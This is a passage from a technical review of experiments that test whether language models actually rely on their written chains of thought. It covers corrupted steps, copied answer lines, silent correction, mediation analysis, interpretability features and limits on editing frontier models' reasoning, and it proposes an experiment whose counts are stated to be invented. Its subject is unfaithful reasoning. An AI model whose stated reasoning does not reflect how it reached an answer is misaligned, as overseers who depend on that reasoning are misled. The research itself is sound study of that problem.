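Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the chain had an answer line and by only 4 when it didn't. The model was mostly copying the answer from that line, so the 76-point drop doesn't show that the late steps mattered more than the early ones. The model couldn't have been answering from the question alone, because its accuracy without a chain was 6%.

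The comparison may use different numbers of problems for the original and edited chains. The paper's tables list 100 for the original chains and 300 for the edited ones, but a figure caption lists 300 for both. The last third of a short chain is also only a step or two, so replacing the answer line with a filler sentence may leave little arithmetic to corrupt. This weaker edit could account for part of the fall from 76 points to 4.

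Garcia also tested whether the same model needed the steps while writing them, by stopping it partway through its own chains and asking for the answer. It was right on 1.5% of problems before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished the chain. A model can therefore need a step to work out an answer but no longer need that step once the answer is written.

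Other models gave similar results. Qwen 2.5-7B answered 76 problems correctly both with and without the answer line. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning changed 74 of those answers when the line was there and 8 when it wasn't. On the competition problems in MATH, the same corruption lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model from 69% to 6% with the boxed final answer in place, and from 54% to 51% without it.

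One other experiment used 60 synthetic problems whose reasoning chains give the necessary quantities in the first third and never restate the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 80% to 3%. Copying can't explain this drop because the chains don't end with the answer, so it looks like the dependence on reasoning that the test is supposed to detect.

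### Correct steps with a wrong answer line

To compare the effects of the steps and the answer line directly, Garcia made chains in which either could be right or wrong. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
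| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

The second row resembles an inserted-error test in which the experimenter forgets to edit the ending. Nearly every answer is still correct, but for most of the problems this can't be because the models silently corrected the steps. In the last row, where the steps were equally bad and the answer line was wrong, the models almost never recovered.

Garcia's estimate that the reasoning has an effect of only 1 to 5 points comes from the chains with a correct answer line. When the line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40% in the smaller model and from 5% to 35% in the larger one. These models relied heavily on the stated answer, but they also used the steps.

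The position of the wrong answer made a large difference. Qwen 2.5-7B copied it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain and 2% when it was in a header above the question. In a separate run using chains it had written itself, Qwen 2.5-3B copied a wrong last line 69% of the time, about as often as with the dataset's solutions. Copying does not come mainly from training models to follow instructions, since a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training copied even more often, at 90%.

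### Copying in larger models

Larger models copied wrong answer lines less often, though the decline was uneven. Garcia used two versions of the test, one with a more forceful wrong ending, and did not run every model on both.

| Model | Copied wrong answer, standard ending (%) | Copied wrong answer, forceful ending (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59 | 100 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 7B | 98 | Not reported |
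| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | Not reported | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6 | 17.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 30 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1 | Not reported |

The paper sometimes describes this as a fall from 100% at 7 billion parameters to 30% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion, but that sequence mixes the two endings and two families of models. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, on the same problems and with the same ending, the rates were 59%, 6% and 1%. The 100% also depends on Garcia's decision to ignore the stray minus sign that Qwen 2.5-7B often put in front of its answers. If the sign is counted, the model copied the wrong answer in 30% of cases, though it never gave the right one under either scoring rule.

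Qwen 2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, kept 94% accuracy despite the wrong ending. It could answer 30 of the 100 problems without a chain, but its accuracy on the other 70 was still 93%, so it must have got most of those answers from the written steps. With the answer line removed, corrupting any third of the chain lowered its accuracy by at most two points. Copying a stated answer can't easily explain this small drop, so silent correction, redundancy and unused steps all remain possible explanations.

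### Three controls

Garcia asks for three controls in any study that corrupts a chain:

- Run the model on the question alone, and check that its accuracy is clearly lower than with the chain.
- Report where the chain states its final answer.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and publish all three results.

Researchers who know where the answer appears in the chain and test errors at every position should be able to detect copying. If every chain ends with the answer, sensitivity to errors at the end may just mean that the model copies the answer from there. Reporting the format doesn't fix this problem, so Garcia also recommends repeating the experiment without the answer line and checking whether the sensitive part of the chain moves. These checks don't show whether a model that ignores an error silently corrected it or reached the answer by a redundant route.

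These controls matter most for completed-chain tests and for deletion tests that leave the conclusion in place. Garcia presents one experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' 2023 protocol, but the main experiment in the 2023 study was a continuation test. The model usually had no later answer line to copy, so Garcia's results don't explain the 2023 scores. A model can still copy the answer in a continuation test if the answer appears before the error, as may have happened with the distilled DeepSeek model that Jia and Mu tested.

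### Wrong results at the end of long calculations

Some much larger models also adopt a wrong result that follows correct steps. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed digits in the results stated in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for long additions, long multiplications and word problems with large numbers. They then gave five reasoning models the question and the altered reasoning, which they described as the model's previous thought.

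One problem was 38,697,082 x 4,133,991. The researchers changed a single digit, which made the product a million too high. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and had the right numbers for the final addition, but wrote the inserted total as their sum. This is close to the reverse of a silent correction, because the model had the right numbers but wrote a false equation to reach the wrong answer.

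Cui and colleagues also tried six word problems with one digit changed. Their scores imply that DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the planted result in every scorable answer, OpenAI's o1 did so a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. These rates are very rough. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without an answer on some of the problems, and o3-mini did worse after a warning that the earlier reasoning might be wrong.

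The models were more likely to notice the error when the researchers changed more digits. In one response, a model wrote that the earlier total was off by $3,000 and gave the correct one. Yee and colleagues found that error size had a similar effect on older models solving much easier problems. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also sometimes reasoned for much less time than when they solved the same problem alone, which suggests that they had mostly accepted the result and only checked it quickly.

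DeepSeek-R1 is about 20 times the size of Qwen 2.5-32B, so size alone doesn't prevent copying. The difficulty of checking the result probably matters too. Qwen 2.5-32B had to check grade-school arithmetic, while DeepSeek-R1 had to choose between its own 15-digit total and the one it was given. But Cui and colleagues put the altered reasoning in the user's message, so the models may also have been deferring to the user.

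### Different kinds of error

How often an answer survives also depends on what the experimenter changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared five changes to partial solutions of GSM8K problems, which 13 models then had to complete:

- a wrong result, such as 42 + 14 = 54
- a change of units, such as minutes to seconds
- a false equation that "the problem author thinks" is right, added after the correct one
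- missing steps, followed by "Therefore, the answer is:"
- extra remarks that don't affect the solution

They used 100 problems for each change. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the same model completing an unaltered solution.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Wrong result | Units | Author's claim | Missing steps | Extra remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
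| Ministral 3B | 3 | -58 | -33 | -7 | -15 | -6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | -56 | -11 | -7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | -35 | -7 | -17 | -3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | -29 | -6 | -2 | -10 | +3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Undisclosed | -25 | -20 | +2 | 0 | -4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | -5 | -5 | +2 | 0 | -1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | -3 | -7 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 675 | -8 | -1 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 | -6 | -6 | -2 | -1 | 0 |
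| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Undisclosed | -4 | -3 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | +1 | -2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Undisclosed | +1 | -3 | -4 | 0 | +1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Undisclosed | -7 | -8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wrong results lowered the accuracy of open models with up to 8 billion parameters by 29 to 58 points, and that of open models with over 100 billion by 3 to 8 points. The gap between these groups is clear, but differences of a few points mean little with 100 problems. The researchers also fitted a trend line in which the share of accuracy a model kept after a wrong result rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in size. They had to guess the size of several closed models, so the slope is only approximate.

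The small losses in the other columns don't prove that models ignore their chains, because many of those changes gave a model no reason to change its answer. In one problem about two people's ages, the extra remarks left the entire solution intact and mentioned the correct age, 19, several more times. In another, 8 x 30 minutes became 14,400 seconds, which is the same length of time, so a model that used that figure correctly would still have reached the right answer of four hours. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal urge caution about the unit changes because many questions don't specify a unit, and a correct time in seconds could be marked wrong.

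The author's claims are also hard to interpret, because the correct equation was still there. Some were absurd, such as the claim that three quarters of 4,000 is -8,528. Ministral 3B did adopt the claim that 14 - 12 = 4, but that claim was the last line of a finished solution, so the model may have deferred to the author or just copied the last number it was given.

### Checking that the error has consequences

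An inserted error can leave the model's answer unchanged because the error doesn't affect the correct answer. If the error changes the boxes in the pencil chain from red to blue, even a model that relies on every line will answer 76. A false number can also make no difference. If the question asks whether more than 50 pencils are left, the answer is yes with either 96 or 98 in the first line. Counting such cases as unchanged answers makes a model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

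The experimenter can avoid this by working out in advance what answer the error would lead to, then keeping only the cases where that answer differs from the original. Yee and colleagues did this by hand, though a program could do it for simple arithmetic. The check has to use the same text the model will see, including any later lines that still contain the original answer.

Knowing which wrong answer the inserted error leads to also makes failures more informative. For the pencil sum, an accuracy score counts both 78 and 41 as wrong, but 78 means the model followed the error, while 41 means only that something went wrong.

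Testers also need to check that an inserted error is plausible. A first line of 12 x 8 = 5 would change the answer to -15 pencils, but no shop can have -15 pencils left. A model that normally follows its text might treat such a line as a typo or damaged text and start the calculation again. The test would then show how the model handles a glaring error, which may be very different from how it handles a believable one.

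Some of the wrong results in *Fragile Thoughts* were this conspicuous. In one of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, 40 - 7 became 89. Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes, then used 33 without saying what had been wrong. But in another problem, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 + 14 = 54 and reached the wrong answer as a result. Because the models and problems differed, these examples can't show that plausibility caused the different outcomes, but they show why tests need to control for it.

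A better error for the pencil sum would be 12 x 8 = 86, which someone could get by forgetting to carry the 1. It leads to 66 pencils, a possible answer that is clearly different from 76. Researchers could then vary the size of the error and report each size separately. They should do the same for different kinds of error, since Jia and Mu found that numerical errors and false statements had very different effects even on the same task. Even a believable error may not affect the model the way its own writing does, as Macar and colleagues found when they compared inserted sentences with ones the model generated at the same point.

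### Access to frontier models

Programmers can't write the start of the reply for several recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended writing the start to control the format, but Anthropic now rejects such requests for Claude Sonnet 5, as it did for Sonnet 4.6.

Programmers can't edit the hidden reasoning either. Anthropic returns it in encrypted blocks, which programmers send back to continue a conversation. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rejects edited, reordered or partly removed blocks. For new accounts using Fable 5.1, Anthropic also checks that the conversation before a block hasn't changed. If it has, the interface rejects the request or, if the programmer chooses, drops the reasoning from that point on.

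These rules also affect the question-only control. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, programmers can't turn off reasoning on Fable 5.1, so they can't guarantee that it will answer without reasoning. They can turn it off on Opus 5, except at the highest effort settings.

Companies differ in how much access they give researchers. In 2025, Cui and colleagues published code for supplying the start of DeepSeek-R1's reply, but reported that they couldn't do this with Doubao in its reasoning mode. They also reported that most interfaces gave no direct access to reasoning tokens. Garcia left out closed frontier models because their standard instructions often prevent the planted chain from working as intended, so the results on copying only cover models up to 32 billion parameters.

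Researchers can still put a faulty chain in the user's message. The models in *Fragile Thoughts* often referred to "the partial solution", which suggests they received it this way. Saffarini's test of Sonnet 4.6 probably had to do the same. But a model may treat a partial solution from a user as work to check, and Tsui found that models overcame errors much more often when the errors seemed to come from the user. The small losses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 may therefore overstate how well these models would recover from an error in their own reasoning.

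Outsiders mostly have to use open models to get direct evidence about errors planted in a model's own reasoning chain. Anthropic's researchers presumably don't face the limits of the public interface, so they could run the test on Fable 5.1 and publish the results.

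## An experiment that would separate the three readings

Three language models could each answer 76 in 90 of 100 trials after an experimenter corrupts one written step of the pencil sum, but for different reasons. The first doesn't use the step to reach its answer, the second corrects the error without writing the correction, and the third has redundant routes to the answer. Because their survival rates are identical, the experimenter has to remove other sources of the answer, separately and together, to tell the models apart.

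This design is a proposal rather than a published protocol, and all its counts are invented. It combines edits that earlier studies mostly made separately. An experimenter would apply every edit to the same 100 problems, structured like the pencil sum but with different numbers, and sort each answer into one of three classes: the original answer (76 in the pencil sum), the answer that follows from the planted error (78 in the pencil sum), or something else.

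### Preparing the chain

The usual first line, 12 x 8 = 96, won't work here. It repeats the two numbers that the experimenter later wants to hide, so a model could read them in the chain and multiply them again. The chain should instead give the product without its factors. It should also give it twice, so that one statement can stay right while the other is wrong:

- The boxes hold 96 pencils altogether.
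- So the shop starts with 96 pencils.

The chain stops there, and the model must immediately say how many pencils are left. It has no answer line to copy and no room to write out the multiplication, so any recovery has to be silent. But the test can't show which errors the model would have corrected openly.

The decorative model works out its answer from the question alone. The correcting model subtracts 20 from the written product, but if that product conflicts with another source, an internal signal makes the model use the other value. The redundant model works out one answer from the written reasoning and another from the question. When the two differ, it usually gives the one from the question, without any error signal.

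Each cell in the table shows how many answers were 76, 78 and something else, in that order. For the error of 980, the middle number is the count of 960 answers instead.

| Edit | Decorative | Correcting | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement says 98 | 90 / 0 / 10 | 90 / 7 / 3 | 90 / 7 / 3 |
| One statement deleted | 90 / 0 / 10 | 97 / 0 / 3 | 97 / 0 / 3 |
| Both statements deleted | 90 / 0 / 10 | 60 / 0 / 40 | 80 / 0 / 20 |
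| Both statements say 98 | 90 / 0 / 10 | 75 / 22 / 3 | 75 / 22 / 3 |
| 12 and 8 hidden in the question, chain intact | 1 / 0 / 99 | 97 / 0 / 3 | 97 / 0 / 3 |
| 12 and 8 hidden, both statements say 98 | 1 / 0 / 99 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 |
| Both statements say 980 | 90 / 0 / 10 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 75 / 22 / 3 |
| Both statements say 98, error signal blocked | 90 / 0 / 10 | 15 / 82 / 3 | 75 / 22 / 3 |

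With 100 problems, a rate of 75% has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The difference between 90% and 97% could easily be due to chance, but a fall from 75% to 15% could not.

### Hiding the numbers in the question

The decorative model is easiest to identify when the number of boxes and the number of pencils per box are removed from the question. It then has nothing to multiply and almost never answers 76, while the other two models take 96 from the chain and subtract 20. If an intact chain lets a model reach the answer in this way, the model can use the written product.

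Corrupting both statements as well shows how the model uses them. If it answers 78, it carried the false product through the subtraction.

However, hiding the numbers also creates a new task. A model may ignore the chain when it can multiply 12 by 8 itself, and use the chain only when the numbers are hidden. In that case, a correct answer with the numbers hidden would show that the model can use the written product, but not that it did so on the original question.

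The experimenter could instead leave the question complete but make the multiplication too hard to do without writing, such as 4,817 boxes of 362 pencils, which is 1,743,754 pencils. If the model fails the question-only control but succeeds with the product written down, the chain must have supplied something the model couldn't work out without it. Gradually increasing the factors would show where this dependence begins, though a model that needs the text for 4,817 x 362 may still ignore it for 12 x 8.

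Larger numbers also make errors harder to correct. A model could tell that 1,743,757 is wrong, because any multiple of 362 is even, but still be unable to find the right product. It might then give an answer that follows from neither the inserted product nor the correct one, which is another reason to record each wrong answer.

A researcher with access to the network can disable the direct route without changing the question. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) did something close to this with Gemma-4-26B, a vision-language model, on a task that sets matching by relation against matching by object. Setting the output of three attention heads to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the damaged model wrote a chain of thought, it was right 100% of the time, so the chain gave it another way to reach the answer. The test didn't insert an error into that chain, so it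 doesn't show what the undamaged model would do if its two routes disagreed.

### Separating correction from redundancy

Hiding the numbers in the question doesn't separate the correcting model from the redundant one. Both answer correctly if either the question is complete or the chain is right, and fail only when the numbers are missing and the chain is wrong. We would expect this pattern from redundancy, but also from silent correction, which needs a second source to correct the error.

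Deleting both statements may help identify a correcting model. In the table, the correcting model answers 76 more often when the chain gives a false product than when it gives none. This could happen if the model can check a product better than it can calculate one. For example, it might use the fact that 2 x 8 ends in 6 to change 98 to 96, but be unable to calculate 96 from scratch. A model that answers directly from the question doesn't use the false number, so it should do at least as well without it. Not finding this pattern would be only weak evidence against correction, because a correcting model might instead recalculate the entire product.

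A model that corrects errors should do so more often when the errors are more conspicuous. When both statements say 980, the correcting model recovers in 95 trials instead of 75, while the redundant model recovers as often as before because it gives the question a fixed weight. But a redundant model that rejects implausible totals such as 960 would also recover more often.

A better comparison would use errors that lead to equally plausible final answers but differ in how easy they are to catch. Replacing the product of 12 x 8 with 97 or 98 leads to believable answers, 77 and 78, but 97 may be easier to catch because it is odd and the product must be even. A model that checks the multiplication might reject 97 more often than 98, while one that judges only the final answers should treat the two alike. The experimenter would first have to show that the model catches odd products more often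 when asked to check them.

The most direct test is to block the error signal. Researchers could compare the model's activations after true and false products, find a component that distinguishes them, and confirm this on new problems. They would then remove that component while the model reads the two statements of 98. In the correcting model, this changes the answer to 78 in 60 of the 75 cases it had answered correctly. The model can still read and subtract, but it no longer rejects the false number.

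This result needs three controls. Removing a random component of the same size should leave the answer at 76, and so should removing the supposed error signal when the chain is intact. The model should also still be able to answer from the question alone after the signal is removed. If it can't, the component may have carried the product itself, and removing it would disable the second route in a redundant model. That model would then also answer 78, even though it never had an error signal.

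The other 15 answers of 76 in the correcting model must have come from somewhere else. Real models will probably show such mixtures, so the experimenter should compare results problem by problem rather than assign the whole model to one reading.

The experimenter can also wait until after the chain to reveal how many pencils the shop gives away. The model then can't have worked out 76 while reading the question, though it may have worked out 96. If it still answers 76, the remaining question is whether the conflict between 96 and 98 caused it to use 96. Even then, some mechanisms will be hard to classify. If disagreement between the question and the chain automatically gives the question more weight, the model has both a second route and something very like an error signal, and either label would be reasonable.

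### The question's effect and the chain's effect

Causal mediation analysis can quantify these comparisons. It splits the effect of a cause on an outcome into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the cause is the question, the mediator is the reasoning chain, and the outcome is the answer.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first published in 2001, gives the usual definitions. To measure a direct effect, one changes the cause but keeps the mediator at the value it would have had without the change. To measure an indirect effect, one leaves the cause alone and gives the mediator the value it would have had with the change.

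For the pencil sum, let q be the original question and q′ the same question with 9 pencils in each box. The model's chain for q, written c, gives a product of 96. Its chain for q′, written c′, gives 108, which leads to 88. If P(q, c) is the probability that the model answers 76 when given q and c, then

Total effect = P(q, c) − P(q′, c′)

Direct effect = P(q, c) − P(q′, c)

Indirect effect = P(q, c) − P(q, c′)

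A perfectly reliable decorative model has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0, because its answer depends on the question and not on the chain. A model that only follows the text has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1. But a reliable correcting model gets the same scores as the decorative one, because it replaces any product that doesn't fit the question. So does a redundant model that always favours the question when its routes give different answers. Swapping questions and chains therefore can't separate the three readings when the model resolves every conflict in the question's favour.

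Removing information gives a different result. Suppose the redundant model answers 76 when only the question's numbers are hidden or only the chain is removed, but fails when both are missing. Removing either source alone then has an effect of 0, although removing both has an effect of 1.

Direct and indirect effects can also fail to add up to the total effect when two causes work only in combination. Pearl imagines a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because it is calculated with the patient taking no aspirin, as they would if untreated. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

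This is a problem for anyone who calculates the chain's effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, defines an action's mediated effect this way and notes that the definition can't serve as evidence for itself. An earlier version reported that the two sides of the equation agreed to within about 5.6 x 10⁻¹⁷, but this only tested the computer's subtraction, and the new version drops the figure. In the redundant pencil model, subtracting the question's effect of 0 from the total of 1 would credit everything to the chain, while subtracting the chain's effect instead would credit everything to the question.

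The agent paper measures an action's direct effect by changing that action and holding all later ones fixed. A completed-chain test measures a line's direct effect in the same way, provided the experimenter changes only that line. A continuation test also measures any effect the line has through later lines.

### Measuring mediation in language models

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied causal mediation to the chains of thought of twelve models. They had GPT-4 write altered versions of questions and discarded poor ones by hand. One question was whether Poseidon was similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaced Vulcan with Neptune. To measure the indirect effect, they gave a model the original question with the chain for the altered one. For the direct effect, they gave it the altered question with the original chain. Each effect is the resulting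 fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

The table shows the results for two models using their own chains. StrategyQA questions require several facts, and the causal task's questions are about causes and effects.

| Model | Task | Accuracy with chain (%) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | StrategyQA | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | StrategyQA | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
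| ChatGPT | GSM8K | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | Causal task | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4 | Causal task | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On GSM8K, the reasoning chain seems to have affected GPT-4's answers much less than ChatGPT's. But Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 judged the altered steps incorrect and then wrote correct ones, which lowered its indirect effect. A low indirect effect can therefore mean that a model reads the chain closely and corrects errors well, even though Paul and colleagues generally treat a high one as a sign of faithfulness.

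The scores Paul and colleagues report are also limited by the model's starting accuracy, since accuracy can't fall below zero. They conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful because the indirect effect on GSM8K fell from 67 points for two-step problems to 0 for seven-step ones in Llama 3 70B, and from 66 to 25 in ChatGPT. But if Llama rarely solved the seven-step problems even with the original chain, its score would be close to zero however much it relied on the text. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't examine the model's internal reasoning process.

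Zaman and Srivastava later used mediation to show that a misleading hint can act through a chain that doesn't mention it. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the chain the model had written without it:

Direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original chain)

For the indirect effect, they left out the hint but supplied the chain the model had written under its influence:

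Indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, hinted chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original chain)

In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the balance between the direct and indirect effects depended on the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata in the prompt gave away the answer, while more of the effect passed through the chain when black squares marked the suggested option. A positive indirect effect is evidence that the chain's content mattered. A near-zero effect would have been much harder to interpret, because a model might have read the hinted chain and corrected it.

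Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for mediation inside the network. They ran each model with and without a chain, then copied activations from the run without it into the positions of the chain's tokens. They measured how far this lowered the log-probability of the answer, and repeated the procedure at randomly chosen positions outside the chain as a control. At each layer, the score is

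CMI = (chain drop − control drop) / (chain drop + control drop)

They set the score to zero when it would otherwise be negative or when both drops are tiny. On StrategyQA, the average score across layers ranged from 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct to 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082 and the larger phi-4 scored 0.0065, a difference they attribute to reasoning training.

The published heatmaps cover 20 prompts each, so these comparisons are tentative. Two unrelated models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical entries in every column of the published table, so at least one row is probably a mistake.

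A score can be near zero even if the model used its chain. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain that an early layer can copy information from the chain to another position. Replacing the activations at the chain's positions in later layers would then come too late to change the answer. Redundant routes could also keep the score low.

### Features shared by answering and reasoning

A test of an error signal would need to both remove and restore parts of a model's activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) did both to study whether a model uses the same internal features when it answers directly as when it answers after a chain of reasoning. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations with a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable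 concept.

They recorded the features active at the position where the model gives its answer, once without a chain and once with it, and identified those active in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

The tests covered five models of up to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Averaged across layers, Δp on ARC-Easy ranged from 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, it was only 0.04 to 0.17. Removing other active features generally had much less effect.

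To test whether the shared features were enough for the answer, Wang and colleagues set the whole activation to zero and then restored only those features:

Recovery = (p_shared − p_zero) / (p_original − p_zero)

A recovery of 1 means the shared features restore the answer's original probability. Average recovery was 1.05, with a spread of 0.09, so they slightly more than restored it. The same number of randomly chosen features gave an average recovery of 0.45.

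That average conceals large differences. For Llama, random features recovered 0.92 to 0.94, almost as much as the shared ones. One reason may be that the random sets came from all the features in the direct run. About 70% of those were shared in Llama, so most of the features in a random set would have been shared too. The recovery results don't include GSM8K, the dataset closest to the pencil sum.

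Even a perfect recovery wouldn't distinguish the three readings. Wang and colleagues regard a high Δp as evidence of a faithful chain, but a model that ignores its chain completely would compute its answer from the question in both runs. It would probably activate many of the same features each time, and removing them would damage its answer. Correcting and redundant models could produce the same result, because they may reach the same features by different routes before they answer.

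The shared features might also represent little more than the answer. Wang and colleagues included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain. They tried to rule out features that merely encode an option letter by identifying those active when the model reads that letter alone. Removing these features from the test hardly changed the effect, but the features involved in reading a "B" may differ from those that prepare the model to write one.

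They also compared Δp with older measures, including the inserted-error test, for Llama on LogiQA and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They don't claim this shows which measure is right, since nobody has a ground truth for faithfulness. But the low correlation suggests that Δp would be a poor way to predict whether an answer survives a planted mistake.

Their procedure would be more useful here if researchers applied it to an inserted error. They could identify features that activate when both statements in the pencil chain give 98 but not when they give 96. If removing these features changed the answer from 76 to 78, and restoring only them brought back 76, the model must have been using them to resist the error. Researchers would still need the question-only control to confirm that the model could work out 96 itself without these features.
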